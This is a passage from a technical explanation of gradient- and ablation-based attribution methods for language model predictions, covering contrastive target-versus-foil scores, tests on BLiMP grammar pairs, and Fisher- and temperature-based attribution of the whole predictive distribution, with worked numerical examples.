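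### The reply that a trained model's logits are fixed

Nobody has added a function to the logits of most models that people want to explain. A trained model has one set of weights, and Semantic Scope gives the exact rate at which a small shift in an embedding can move one of the model's logits. On this view, the score is well defined, and it doesn't matter that other models have the same outputs but different gradients.

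The score is well defined and useful for studying how the model computes that particular logit. But it can't show whether a word in the prompt makes the target more probable, because that also depends on the other logits. In the example with rates of 8, 8 and 4, strengthening "from" raises the logit of "barks" at a rate of 4, but the log-probability of "barks" falls at a rate of 3.6 because the weighted average of the rates is 7.6. If a token raises every logit at the same rate, as in a case that Lerma and Lucas work through, it may have a high score for every word without changing any probability.

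The log-probability also has weaknesses. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, very rapid wave to the loss can change its gradient a lot while hardly changing its value. A wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 can change a slope by up to 10. This affects the gradient because a derivative measures the effect of very small changes, but ablation would be almost unaffected. A common shift in the logits, by contrast, can distort both gradient and ablation results for a single logit.

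A user who prefers logits can remove the part they share by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary from each one. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) describes this as a projection that keeps only the differences that affect the softmax output. In the example, the average rate is 1.67 for "from" and 1.33 for "dog", so their scores for the centred logit of "barking" are 1.33 and 0.67. Adding 5 to every rate for "from" no longer changes its score.

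But centring puts "from" first again, because the plain average gives equal weight to the improbable "barks" and the likely "crying". In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of the average comes from words the model would almost never write. On the bird images, Wang and Wang found that subtracting a plain average over the other classes gave almost the same heatmaps as the raw logit.

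A centred logit can even rise while the word becomes less probable. Centring therefore only approximately measures how much a component raises the target's probability, although *Every Component Is a Lookup* describes it as a way to measure this. Suppose a prompt word changed the logits of "barking", "crying" and "barks" at rates of 2, 1 and −3. The plain average is 0, so the centred logit of "crying" would rise at a rate of 1. The average weighted by the words' probabilities is 1.2, so the log-probability of "crying" would fall at a rate of 0.2.

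## Explaining one word against another with the logit difference

We can pick one plausible alternative to "barking", such as "crying", and subtract its logit instead of the average logit over the whole vocabulary. This removes the influences that the two words share and fits the way people often ask for explanations.

### "Why this rather than that?"

Yin and Neubig build on the philosopher Peter Lipton's 1990 account of questions of the form "why P rather than Q?". Lipton's *Making a Difference* introduces the underlying problem with the example of a fire. Oxygen and a spark both caused the fire, but normally only the spark explains it. The oxygen can't explain why the fire started today rather than yesterday, because it was there on both days. On Lipton's account, we explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q.

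In the invented example, "from" raises the logits of "barking" and "crying" equally, so it doesn't explain why the model prefers "barking". "Dog" can explain the preference because it raises the logit of "barking" without changing the logit of "crying".

Asking why a model wrote "barking" rather than "crying" is a contrastive question, which concerns only what separates the two words. Asking why it wrote "barking" and not "crying" is broader. It amounts to asking why the model wrote "barking", because a model that fills the gap with "barking" has not filled it with "crying".

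For a language model, P is the target word and Q is the foil. The attribution target is the logit difference

Δ = z_target − z_foil

which, as before, is the logarithm of how many times as probable the target is as the foil.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a probabilistic theory can't explain why one thing happened rather than another unless it gives the first a higher probability. This matters when a program samples from the model, which in the example writes "crying" in about three runs out of ten. We can still compute Δ with "crying" as the target and "barking" as the foil, but it is −0.69, so the prompt explains only why "crying" was less likely than "barking".

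### Three contrastive scores

Yin and Neubig take three existing methods and replace the score of the target word with the difference between target and foil. The first two use the gradient of Δ with respect to a token's embedding. In the notation used so far, it is

g*ₜ = ∂Δ / ∂xₜ = (w_target − w_foil)ᵀJₜ

where w_target and w_foil are the two unembedding rows. A program can subtract one row from the other and send the result back through the network in a single backward pass, so the contrast costs no more than explaining one logit.

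The contrastive gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries:

scoreₜ = Σₖ |g*ₜₖ|

Contrastive gradient × input takes the dot product with the embedding:

scoreₜ = g*ₜ · xₜ

Contrastive erasure blanks the token and measures how far the difference falls:

scoreₜ = Δ(x) − Δ(x₋ₜ)

Here x₋ₜ is the prompt with the embedding of token t set to zero. Each run gives both logits, so this takes no more compute than ordinary erasure.

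For gradient × input and erasure, the contrastive score is the target's ordinary score minus the foil's. This doesn't hold for the gradient norm. Suppose the gradient at some token is (3, 0) for the target and (0, 3) for the foil. Each has an L1 norm of 3, so subtracting the norms would give zero, but the contrastive gradient is (3, −3), which has an L1 norm of 6. The token matters a lot to the choice because shifting its embedding one way favours the target and shifting it another way favours the foil. The norm has no sign, so a high score doesn't show which word the token favours.

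The target logit's gradient can be written as c + a and the foil's as c + b, where c is the part they share. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a − b, whatever c is. This removes the arbitrary shift that made single logits ambiguous, along with any real influence that acts equally on both words. Tan and colleagues, who study wrong outputs, say that one reason to use the logit difference is that it removes shared computation.

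A token with a score of zero may still be essential to the prediction. If we blanked "from", the model might well write neither "barking" nor "crying". The zero means only that small changes to "from" don't make either word more likely relative to the other.

### The foil changes the explanation

The scores for "barking" in the invented example follow from the table of rates.

| Foil | Score for "from" | Score for "dog" |
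|---|---|---|
| crying | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| barks | 3 − (−1) = 4 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

"Dog" accounts for the whole preference for "barking" over "crying", and "from" accounts for the whole preference for "barking" over "barks". Both explanations are correct, but neither is the only explanation of "barking".

The log-probability score from the previous section is the sum of the two contrasts, each weighted by its foil's probability. This gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for "from" and 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.6 for "dog", the same figures as before. The sum doesn't show which foil each influence works against.

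Yin and Neubig found a third answer in GPT-2. With "walking" as the foil, the word that favoured "barking" was "stop". They suggest that "stop" makes "barking" more likely than a verb without negative connotations. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) illustrates the same dependence on the foil in text classifiers by comparing the reasons for labelling someone a dentist rather than an accountant with the reasons for labelling the same person a dentist rather than a surgeon.

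A foil can also reveal evidence that the ordinary explanation misses. In their preprint, Yin and Neubig apply gradient × input to a model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French. The model has written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" and continues with "votre", the polite word for "your". The ordinary explanation highlights only words in the English sentence, which can't explain the politeness because English "your" has one form. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the explanation also highlights the French words "Vous" and "pouvez", which are already in the polite form.

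### A difference of logits or of probabilities

Yin and Neubig subtract one "model output" from another in their formulas, but they are inconsistent about what the output is. They give the logit as an example when defining the gradient norm, but refer to the difference between the model's probabilities when discussing limitations. They probably meant the logit, because Inseq's documentation describes the logit difference as the function they originally used and lists the probability difference as a separate option.

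Log-probabilities would give the same scores as logits, because the normalising term is the same for both words and cancels. Probabilities give different ones. Let m be the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by probability. The gradient of the probability difference is

p_target(∇z_target − m) − p_foil(∇z_foil − m)

For "barking" against "crying", this gives "from" a score of 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12 and "dog" a score of 0.36 + 0.42 = 0.78. "From" no longer scores zero because strengthening it takes probability away from "barks" and divides it between the other two words in the ratio 2 to 1. This widens the gap between their probabilities, although "barking" is still exactly twice as probable as "crying". On Lipton's account this shouldn't count as a reason for preferring "barking", because "from" helps both words in the same proportion. The logit difference therefore suits the contrastive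 question better.

A probability difference also leaves the size of the preference unclear. Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* uses one to explain an Italian translation of "I said hi to the manager". The model writes "il manager", with the masculine article, and the attribution falls mostly on "manager", which the tutorial presents as a case of gender bias. The tutorial describes "il" as 70% more likely than the feminine "la". Since the function subtracts probabilities, this presumably means a gap of 0.7. The probabilities could then be 0.85 and 0.15, a ratio of about 6, or 0.701 and 0.001, a ratio of about 700.

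Researchers sometimes attribute both logits and probabilities within one study. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which uses attribution without a foil, attributes the raw logit with its gradient methods and the probability with erasure. If the erasure and gradient results disagree, the cause could be the different outputs rather than the different methods.

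Yin and Neubig describe the contrastive gradient as showing how much a token raises the target's probability while lowering the foil's, but a positive score guarantees neither. If a prompt word raised the logits of "barking", "crying" and "barks" at rates of 1, 0 and 6, its score for "barking" against "crying" would be 1. But if the average of the rates, weighted by each word's probability, is 1.2, the log-probability of "barking" would fall at a rate of 0.2, more slowly than that of "crying", which would fall at 1.2.

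### Testing the scores against known grammar

To test whether contrastive scores pick out the right words, Yin and Neubig needed sentences where those words are known in advance. They used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For example, "themselves" is acceptable after "Many teenagers were helping" but "herself" is not, and the evidence for this is the word "teenagers". Yin and Neubig wrote rules that find such evidence automatically for 12 of the sets, although their tables list only 11. They then computed contrastive scores for the grammatical word, with the ungrammatical word as the foil, in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion).

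One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence has the highest attribution, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, and the measure averages these scores.

| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
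| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The contrast helps every method slightly on both models. Random scores reach 0.58 and 0.59 because a prompt of a few words has few wrong tokens to choose from. Some of the ordinary methods do no better than random, and the best contrastive method is well short of 1.

The results behind these averages differ widely between kinds of grammar. The next table gives GPT-2's mean reciprocal ranks for six of the sets, with the average distance in tokens between the evidence and the gap.

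| Evidence | Distance | Gradient × input, ordinary | Gradient × input, contrastive | Erasure, ordinary | Erasure, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun's antecedent | 2.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Number of a pronoun's antecedent | 2.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Subject of a verb, with another noun between | 3.94 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| "This" or "these" before an adjective and noun | 2.05 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
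| "This" or "these" directly before a noun | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Regular plural subject of a verb | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The contrast helps more when the evidence is further back. Across the sets, the gain from the contrast correlates with distance at 0.84 for gradient × input on GPT-2, 0.73 for the gradient norm and 0.62 for erasure. Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations better capture decisions that need longer-range context.

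At least for gradient × input, the pattern may reflect a bias toward the last token in the ordinary score. A score that is nearly always highest on the last token will do very well when the evidence is there and poorly when it isn't, which could account for much of the 0.98 in the table. "Longer-range" also means four tokens at most, and the correlations are based on only about a dozen sets. On GPT-Neo, the correlations are weaker for the two gradient methods, at 0.56 and 0.41, and negative for erasure, at −0.51, so the contrast tended to help erasure more when the evidence was close.

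The result for "this" directly before a noun is harder to explain. The word decides between "mouse" and "mice", so its effect shouldn't cancel. Yet contrastive erasure on GPT-2 ranks it below chance (0.36 against 0.45 for random scores). On GPT-Neo, the same method scores 0.81 on the same set, against 0.54 for ordinary erasure, so the contrast doesn't always fail on these sentences. The failure may come from the effect of blanking a word in GPT-2, or GPT-2 may handle these sentences differently.

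One of the rules is also doubtful. "Even these trucks have ever slowed" is ungrammatical because "ever" needs a word such as "not" or "few" earlier in the sentence. Yin and Neubig count "even" as the evidence, but the error comes from the absence of such a word, and an input attribution can score only the words that are present.

The contrast improved every method on every measure when GPT-2 preferred the grammatical word, but the results were mixed when it didn't. People most want explanations of mistakes, but this test can penalize accurate ones. If GPT-2 wrote "herself" because "teenagers" had little effect on its prediction, an accurate explanation should give "teenagers" a low score, and the test would count that against it.

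### Can people predict the model better?

Yin and Neubig then ran a user study with ten graduate students in machine learning. The students saw a prompt, two candidate words and an explanation of GPT-2's choice, and guessed which word GPT-2 preferred. Half of the 20 word pairs came from BLiMP, and half were pairs that GPT-2 easily confuses, such as "snow" and "winter". Each student judged ten pairs with 40 sentences each, for 4,000 judgements in total. GPT-2 was right on half of the sentences, so a student who always chose the correct word would match GPT-2's preference only half the time.

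Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4% of the time. Gradient × input raised this to 64.0%, and its contrastive version to 65.6%. Erasure raised it to 63.1%, and contrastive erasure to 64.6%. The contrast added about 1.5 percentage points for each method. Yin and Neubig call the improvement significant, but the p-value in their appendix is 0.050, which is the usual threshold for significance.

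The explanations did little to reveal GPT-2's mistakes. On sentences where the model chose the wrong word, the students scored 48.3% without help and 52.3% with either contrastive method, both close to chance.

The students did find contrastive erasure much more useful than ordinary erasure, rating its explanations useful 64.9% of the time, compared with 46.5%. These ratings had some basis, since the students were right 70.5% of the time when they found a contrastive erasure explanation useful and 53.7% of the time when they didn't. But the contrast raised perceived usefulness much more than it raised accuracy, so people's impressions are a poor guide to how much it helps them.

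### Foils that need the same evidence

If the explanation depends on the foil, foils that differ from the target in the same way should require similar evidence. Yin and Neubig tested this by explaining 80 common words against each of 10,000 foils, in 500 sentences per target. They used two gradient methods, and computed and sorted the resulting 800 million explanations in about 48 hours on eight graphics cards. For each target, they joined each foil's scores across all the sentences into one vector, then clustered the foils by the similarity of their vectors.

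Many of the groups make grammatical sense. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". For the singular "page", one group consisted of plurals such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". Other groups are less clear. One group of foils for "five" included "the", "to", "a" and "in", which have little in common except that they aren't numbers.

Some of this grouping is unavoidable, because foils with nearly identical unembedding rows always get nearly identical explanations. The contrastive gradients for two foils differ only by the difference between their unembedding rows, multiplied by the Jacobian. Yin and Neubig checked for this by listing the words whose embeddings are closest to one member of each group. This check is suitable because GPT-2 uses the same vectors as embeddings and as unembedding rows. The neighbours of "she" include "he", "they" and "it", but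 the group containing "she" has only feminine pronouns. The explanations therefore seem to reflect more than the closeness of the vectors, although the published groups are selected examples.

The groups also show which words in the prompt GPT-2 uses to choose one word over another. "Relativity" in the prompt favoured "black" over other colours, presumably because of black holes. More surprisingly, when the model chose between "he" and a man's name, an earlier mention of that name favoured "he".

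### Choosing a foil

One option is to compare the target with the runner-up, the second most probable word, which is "crying" in the example. The runner-up is the model's closest alternative, and choosing it requires no judgement from the user. But it can be a trivial variant of the target. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for "black", "Black" and "BLACK", and an explanation of why the model preferred one spelling to another may be useless to someone interested in the meaning.

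A second option is a minimal pair, in which the foil differs from the target only in the respect the user cares about, as "barks" differs from "barking" in verb form. But in BLiMP's sentence "Amanda was respected by some waitresses", the foil for "waitresses" is "picture", which differs in being both singular and inanimate. In *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) attribute the choice of "waitresses" over "waitress" to "some", and the choice of a person over an object mainly to "respected". Using "picture" as the foil mixes these two kinds of evidence. A minimal pair may also consist of words the model would hardly ever write, in which case the explanation concerns a choice that barely affects the prediction.

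The foil can also be a group of words. One way to define the contrast is to compare the total probability of a target group A with that of a foil group B:

Δ = log Σ_{i∈A} pᵢ − log Σ_{j∈B} pⱼ

The gradient is the average logit gradient of the words in A minus that of the words in B, with each word weighted by its share of its group's probability. If A is "barking" and B is everything else, this is the gradient of the log-odds from the previous section, with scores of 1 for "from" and 1.5 for "dog". If A holds the two "-ing" words and B holds "barks", "from" scores 3 − (−1) = 4. "Dog" raises the logits of the "-ing" words at an average rate of 1.33 and the logit of "barks" at a rate of 2, so it scores −0.67 and slightly favours the wrong verb form.

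Groups suit practical questions about a kind of word rather than any single word. Feng and colleagues used a list of toxic words as the target and all other words as the foil to find the parts of a prompt that lead to toxic text. They blanked the top-scoring 15% of tokens in 1,225 prompts and let GPT-2 continue. The average toxicity, as rated by an automatic classifier, fell from 0.49 to 0.24 with the contrastive gradient norm and to 0.26 with contrastive gradient × input. A filter that stopped GPT-2 from writing the words on a fixed list reduced it only to 0.36. The high-scoring tokens evidently contributed to the toxicity, but we can't tell how much the contrast helped identify them because the comparison didn't include an ordinary gradient method.

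### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can satisfy people without describing the model correctly. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, call an explanation plausible if it agrees with the words people would mark as reasons, and faithful if it identifies the words the model relied on most. They test the common claim that contrastive explanations are closer to how people explain things.

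They took short biographies of people in five medical professions from an existing dataset. For 100 of them, annotators marked the words that showed why the person was, for example, a surgeon, or why they were a surgeon rather than a physician. Annotators marked four words on average with a foil and eight without one. In a biography of a surgeon, they marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil, presumably because a physician has one too. But the choice of words wasn't otherwise very different. Annotators who answered different questions agreed about as well as annotators who answered the same one.

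Eberle and colleagues then trained three kinds of model to name the profession, each in three sizes, and explained their decisions with and without a foil. Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backward through the layers. Both versions of the explanations matched the human annotations about equally well. They were also closely correlated with each other, at 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, a model that reads the whole text at once, and 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2. On two sets of texts with only positive and negative labels, the correlation was above 0.99. This is expected, because a model with two classes can learn equal and opposite logits, and their difference is then twice the logit being explained.

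These results count against the claim that people naturally explain by contrast, but they don't transfer easily to next-word prediction, because even GPT-2 had only five possible outputs here. The third model, T5, writes its label as text, so its logits cover a whole vocabulary. Its correlations were only 0.38 to 0.62 on the biographies, so the foil made much more difference. T5 differs from the other two models in other ways, but the result fits Eberle and colleagues' view that contrast is most useful for models that generate text. They also found that the two kinds of explanation differed more when the model was less certain, which is when a close competitor exists.

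The same study shows how faithfulness can make an explanation less plausible. The models' explanations often ranked gendered words among the five most important for nurses and surgeons, while no annotator marked any. If a classifier uses "she" as a sign that someone is a nurse, a faithful explanation has to highlight "she", so it will agree less with the human annotations.

Yin and Neubig's grammar test is also closer to a test of plausibility, because it compares the scores with what a grammarian would mark. Feng and colleagues used the same 11 sets to measure faithfulness. They replaced every token of the prompt with a blank, put the tokens back in order of their scores, and measured how probable the target became relative to the foil. If the scores are faithful, the first tokens restored should bring back most of the preference. Integrated gradients, their conventional baseline without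 a contrast, scored 63.7 out of 100 on GPT-2. The contrastive gradient norm scored the same, and contrastive gradient × input scored 64.7. On Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 (2023), all three scored between 59.7 and 60.0.

Integrated gradients differ from the other two methods in more than the target, so the comparison isn't clean. But the test measures the target against the foil, which should favour the contrastive methods, and they hardly benefited. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers and does not depend on either word, scored 64.1 on GPT-2. Feng and colleagues' own method, which tracks the gap between the two words' probabilities as the prompt grows from its last token backward, scored 70.5. This method uses the same kind of contrast as the gradient methods but measures it on actual pieces of the prompt, so the weak results of the contrastive gradients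 may be due more to the gradients than to the contrast.

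## Attributing the whole predictive distribution

Attributing a difference of two logits requires a foil, a second word to compare with the first, and some predictions have no obvious one. When a model translates a difficult line of poetry, several words may be reasonable ways to begin, and comparing two of them explains only a small part of the prompt's effect. Whole-distribution attribution needs no foil because it scores each input token by how much it affects all the probabilities together.

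This requires one number for how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the KL divergence. If p is the original distribution and q is the distribution after some change to the prompt,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise.

### Why the first derivative is zero

Liu and colleagues point out that if we differentiate the KL divergence with respect to each token's embedding, as we did with a logit, we get zero for every token. At the actual input, q equals p, so the divergence is at its minimum, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero.

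In the invented example, strengthening "from" by 0.1 changes the probabilities of "barking", "crying" and "barks" from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07, which gives a divergence of 0.0065. Weakening "from" by 0.1 also gives a positive divergence, 0.0080. Strengthening "from" by only 0.05 gives a divergence of 0.0017, about a quarter of 0.0065. If the slope were nonzero, halving the change would have roughly halved the divergence.

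Ablation doesn't have this problem, because blanking a word is a large change. We could blank "dog" and use the divergence between the original and new distributions as the score. That takes one run per token and has the usual weaknesses of ablation. Derivatives take less compute, but to use them here we need the second-order term.

### The spread of the logit changes

Let aᵢ be the change in the logit of word i. Substituting the softmax into the KL divergence gives

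KL(p ‖ q) = log(Σᵢ pᵢ exp(aᵢ)) − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ

For small changes, the first term is approximately the average of the aᵢ plus half their variance, with each word weighted by its probability. The average cancels against the second term, which leaves

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ [Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ)²]

The distribution therefore changes only to the extent that the logits change by different amounts. If a token raises every logit equally, the variance of these changes is zero, so the common shift that makes a single logit ambiguous has no effect here.

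A small shift δ in the embedding of token t changes the logits by WJₜδ. Writing the variance with matrices gives the form that Liu and colleagues use:

KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ δᵀFₜδ

Fₜ = JₜᵀFJₜ

F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. F is the Fisher information matrix for the hidden state, and it measures how strongly the distribution changes when y moves in a given direction. Fₜ is the pullback of F to the token's embedding, and it measures how strongly the distribution changes when that embedding moves.

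The formula describes only small changes. It is exact to second order in δ, even though it uses only the first derivatives of a nonlinear network. The network's curvature adds terms of size δ² to the logit changes, but the variance multiplies logit changes together, so those terms enter the divergence only at size δ³. Liu and colleagues prove this with the chain rule and conclude that Fₜ is the exact second derivative of the divergence.

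To get one score per token, they average over shifts of length ε in random directions. The average divergence is

ε² tr(Fₜ) / 2d

where d is the number of coordinates and tr(Fₜ), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of Fₜ. They call the trace the total information at position t. We will call it the token's total sensitivity.

In the invented example each word has a single strength, so its total sensitivity is just the variance of its three rates. The rates of "from" differ from their weighted average, 2.6, by 0.4, 0.4 and −3.6, so the variance is

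0.6 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 12.96 = 1.44

For "dog", the differences are 0.6, −1.4 and 0.6, and the variance is

0.6 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.96 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.84

For a step of 0.1, the approximation gives a divergence of 0.0072 for "from" and 0.0042 for "dog". The exact values are 0.0065 and 0.0041.

These differences are the derivatives of the three log-probabilities. A token's total sensitivity is therefore the squared length of the log-probability gradient, averaged over the next words the model might write. We can estimate it by sampling a few next words, backpropagating each word's log-probability, and averaging the squared lengths of the resulting gradients.

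### A sum of two-word contrasts

The total sensitivity is closely related to the logit difference. Liu and colleagues don't draw out the connection, but it follows from their formula. Draw two words independently from the predictive distribution. The average squared gap between their logit changes is twice the variance, and each pair of different words can come up in two orders, so

variance = Σ pᵢpⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)²

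where the sum counts each pair once. Applying this to every coordinate of the embedding gives

tr(Fₜ) = Σ pᵢpⱼ‖(wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀJₜ‖²

The expression between the bars is the contrastive gradient for words i and j, so total sensitivity is the sum of all two-word contrasts, each squared and weighted by the product of the two words' probabilities. The table shows this calculation for the example.

| Pair | Weight | Gap rate for "from" | Contribution | Gap rate for "dog" | Contribution |
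|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| barking, crying | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.72 |
| barking, barks | 0.06 | 4 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| crying, barks | 0.03 | 4 | 0.48 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Total | | | 1.44 | | 0.84 |

The totals match the variances. "From" has the larger effect on the whole distribution, although it contributes nothing to the choice between the two most likely words. Its score comes entirely from separating the "-ing" forms from "barks", which has a probability of only 0.1. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so an unlikely word can still account for most of a score if the token moves its logit far enough from the others.

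If only two words have substantial probability, nearly all the weight falls on that pair. The total is then p(1 − p) times the squared length of the contrastive gradient, where p is the probability of one of the two words. Since p(1 − p) is the same for every input token, attributing the whole distribution ranks the tokens in the same order as the contrast with the runner-up, provided we measure the gradient by its Euclidean length rather than by Yin and Neubig's sum of absolute values.

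### Fisher Scope keeps one direction

Computing the total sensitivity exactly can take a great many backward passes. Liu and colleagues reduce this to one by splitting F into its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on in the space of hidden states. Each has an eigenvalue λₖ that measures how strongly the distribution reacts to a move along it. In these terms,

tr(Fₜ) = Σₖ λₖ‖uₖᵀJₜ‖²

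Fisher Scope keeps only the direction with the largest eigenvalue, and drops λ₁ because it is the same for every token:

scoreₜ = ‖u₁ᵀJₜ‖

A program can compute u₁ from the unembedding matrix and the probabilities without running the network again. It then backpropagates u₁ through the network, where Semantic Scope would backpropagate the target's unembedding row.

In the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 model, the leading direction accounted for about 37% of the trace of F on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. The top ten directions accounted for about 65%, and it took around a thousand to approach 100%.

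These percentages describe the hidden state, and the share for an individual token can be very different. Suppose the hidden state in the example had two coordinates, the strength of "from" and the strength of "dog". The unembedding rows would then be the rates (3, 2), (3, 0) and (−1, 2). F would have 1.44 and 0.84 on its diagonal and −0.24 off the diagonal. Its leading direction would be about (0.94, −0.33), with an eigenvalue of 1.52, or 67% of the trace.

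A step along this direction raises the logits of "barking" and "crying" and lowers that of "barks", so the direction mostly concerns the verb form. Fisher Scope gives "from" a score of 0.94 and "dog" a score of 0.33. The method captures 94% of the total sensitivity for "from" but only 20% for "dog", which mainly affects the choice between "barking" and "crying".

The leading direction also depends on the units of the hidden state. We could divide the "dog" coordinate by 3 and multiply the matching column of W by 3. Every logit would stay the same for every prompt, and so would the total sensitivities of 1.44 and 0.84. But the leading direction would point mostly along the "dog" coordinate, and Fisher Scope would give "from" 0.12 and "dog" 0.33, reversing their order. A trained model has one set of units, so its Fisher scores are well defined, but they partly reflect how the model happens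 to store its hidden state.

How much of F a single direction misses depends on how many words have substantial probability. With two such words, F has only one significant direction, and Fisher Scope is the two-word contrast up to scale. With many, a single direction can miss most of the trace. If seven words are equally likely and their unembedding rows are perpendicular and equally long, F has six equal nonzero eigenvalues. Any one eigenvector chosen from these six then keeps only a sixth of the trace, and the choice is arbitrary.

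This is awkward because whole-distribution attribution is most attractive for predictions with many candidates. Liu and colleagues report that using up to 256 directions improved their ablation results on LAMBADA only slightly, so the missing directions may matter little there. But readers can work out the last word of a LAMBADA passage from its context, so the dataset is a poor test of predictions with many good answers.

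### Translating Dante

Liu and colleagues' main example of such a prediction is a translation of Dante's *Inferno* from Italian to English. They gave the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 model the Italian text and scored how strongly each Italian word influenced the model's predictive distribution at each position in the English.

Where Italian and English matched word for word, the attribution for an English word fell on its Italian equivalent. For example, the model gave "world" a high probability, and the attribution fell on "mondo". The phrase "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi", literally "I pray thee to bring ...", was harder because English would order the words differently. The model spread its probability over several words that would each start a different phrasing, and the scores spread over several Italian words.

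Liu and colleagues conclude that the model translates word by word where possible and by phrases otherwise. They argue that Semantic Scope would explain only one arbitrarily chosen candidate, while Fisher Scope covers the uncertainty among all of them. The argument is sound for total sensitivity, but Fisher Scope covers only one way the candidates trade off. Liu and colleagues also don't compare the two scores on this phrase. If all the candidates depended on the same Italian words, Semantic Scope might have highlighted those words too.

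The spread of the scores is also only weak evidence about the model's strategy. When the model is unsure, different candidates may depend on different Italian words, and the combined score would then look like a response to the whole phrase. Separate contrasts between the leading candidates could distinguish these two cases.

### No sign and no particular word

Total sensitivity squares every gap, so it doesn't show which way the probabilities moved. If "from" lowered the two "-ing" forms and raised "barks" at the same rates, it would still score 1.44.

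The score also doesn't show which words are involved. The 1.44 for "from" could come from any pair in the table, and a real vocabulary has billions of pairs. We can check a few words by computing the gradients of their log-probabilities. For "from", these are 0.4 for "barking", 0.4 for "crying" and −3.6 for "barks", so strengthening "from" mainly makes "barks" less likely. Each word we check takes a backward pass, and we have to choose the words ourselves, much as we would choose a foil.

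Because Fisher Scope drops the eigenvalue, its scores also can't show that one prompt's prediction is easier to shift than another's, though they can rank the tokens within a prompt. Suppose two words share all the probability, and the Jacobian is the same whether they have 0.5 each or 0.999 and 0.001. The total sensitivity includes the factor p(1 − p), so it is about 250 times smaller in the second case, but the Fisher scores are identical.

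### Temperature Scope and entropy

Sometimes we care only about how confident the model is. Liu and colleagues' Temperature Scope is named after the temperature setting that many programs offer for sampling text. All the logits are divided by the temperature, so a low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it.

The length of the hidden state works like the inverse of this temperature. Because z = Wy, doubling the length of y without changing its direction doubles every logit. In the example, this would change the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Temperature Scope therefore attributes the length ‖y‖. If ŷ is y divided by its own length, the score is

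scoreₜ = ‖ŷᵀJₜ‖

Liu and colleagues connect this to entropy, the standard measure of a distribution's uncertainty:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability and highest when all words are equally likely. Write β for the length of y, and let V be the variance of the logits after dividing them by β, with each word weighted by its probability. If the direction of y stays fixed,

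dH/dβ = −βV

Entropy therefore always falls as y grows longer, unless all the logits are equal. Because the factor −βV is the same for every input token, Liu and colleagues conclude that Temperature Scope ranks the tokens in the same order as an attribution of entropy would.

The conclusion holds only while the direction of y is fixed, a condition they state. A change to a prompt word normally changes the direction as well as the length, and so changes the shape of the distribution. We can drop the condition and differentiate the entropy in full. The gradient with respect to the hidden state turns out to be

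∇H = −Fy

Temperature Scope uses ŷ instead. The two are guaranteed to give the same ranking only if y is an eigenvector of F.

With the two-coordinate hidden state from before, y must be about (0.45, 0.35) to produce the example's probabilities. Temperature Scope then gives "from" a score of 0.79 and "dog" 0.61. The entropy falls at a rate of 0.56 as "from" grows stronger and 0.18 as "dog" does. Both measures rank "from" above "dog", but "from" has about three times the effect of "dog" on the entropy and only 1.3 times its Temperature Scope score. The two measures could rank other words differently. A token that moved y at right angles to Fy would leave the entropy unchanged, to first order, but could still get a nonzero Temperature Scope score.

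The final normalisation causes a further difficulty. Liu and colleagues define y as the hidden state after this step. LLaMA models use RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by the square root of its average squared entry, then multiplies each coordinate by a gain learned in training. After the division, every vector has length √d, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The length of y can therefore vary only because the gains differ between coordinates, and it is large when the hidden state is concentrated in coordinates with large gains.

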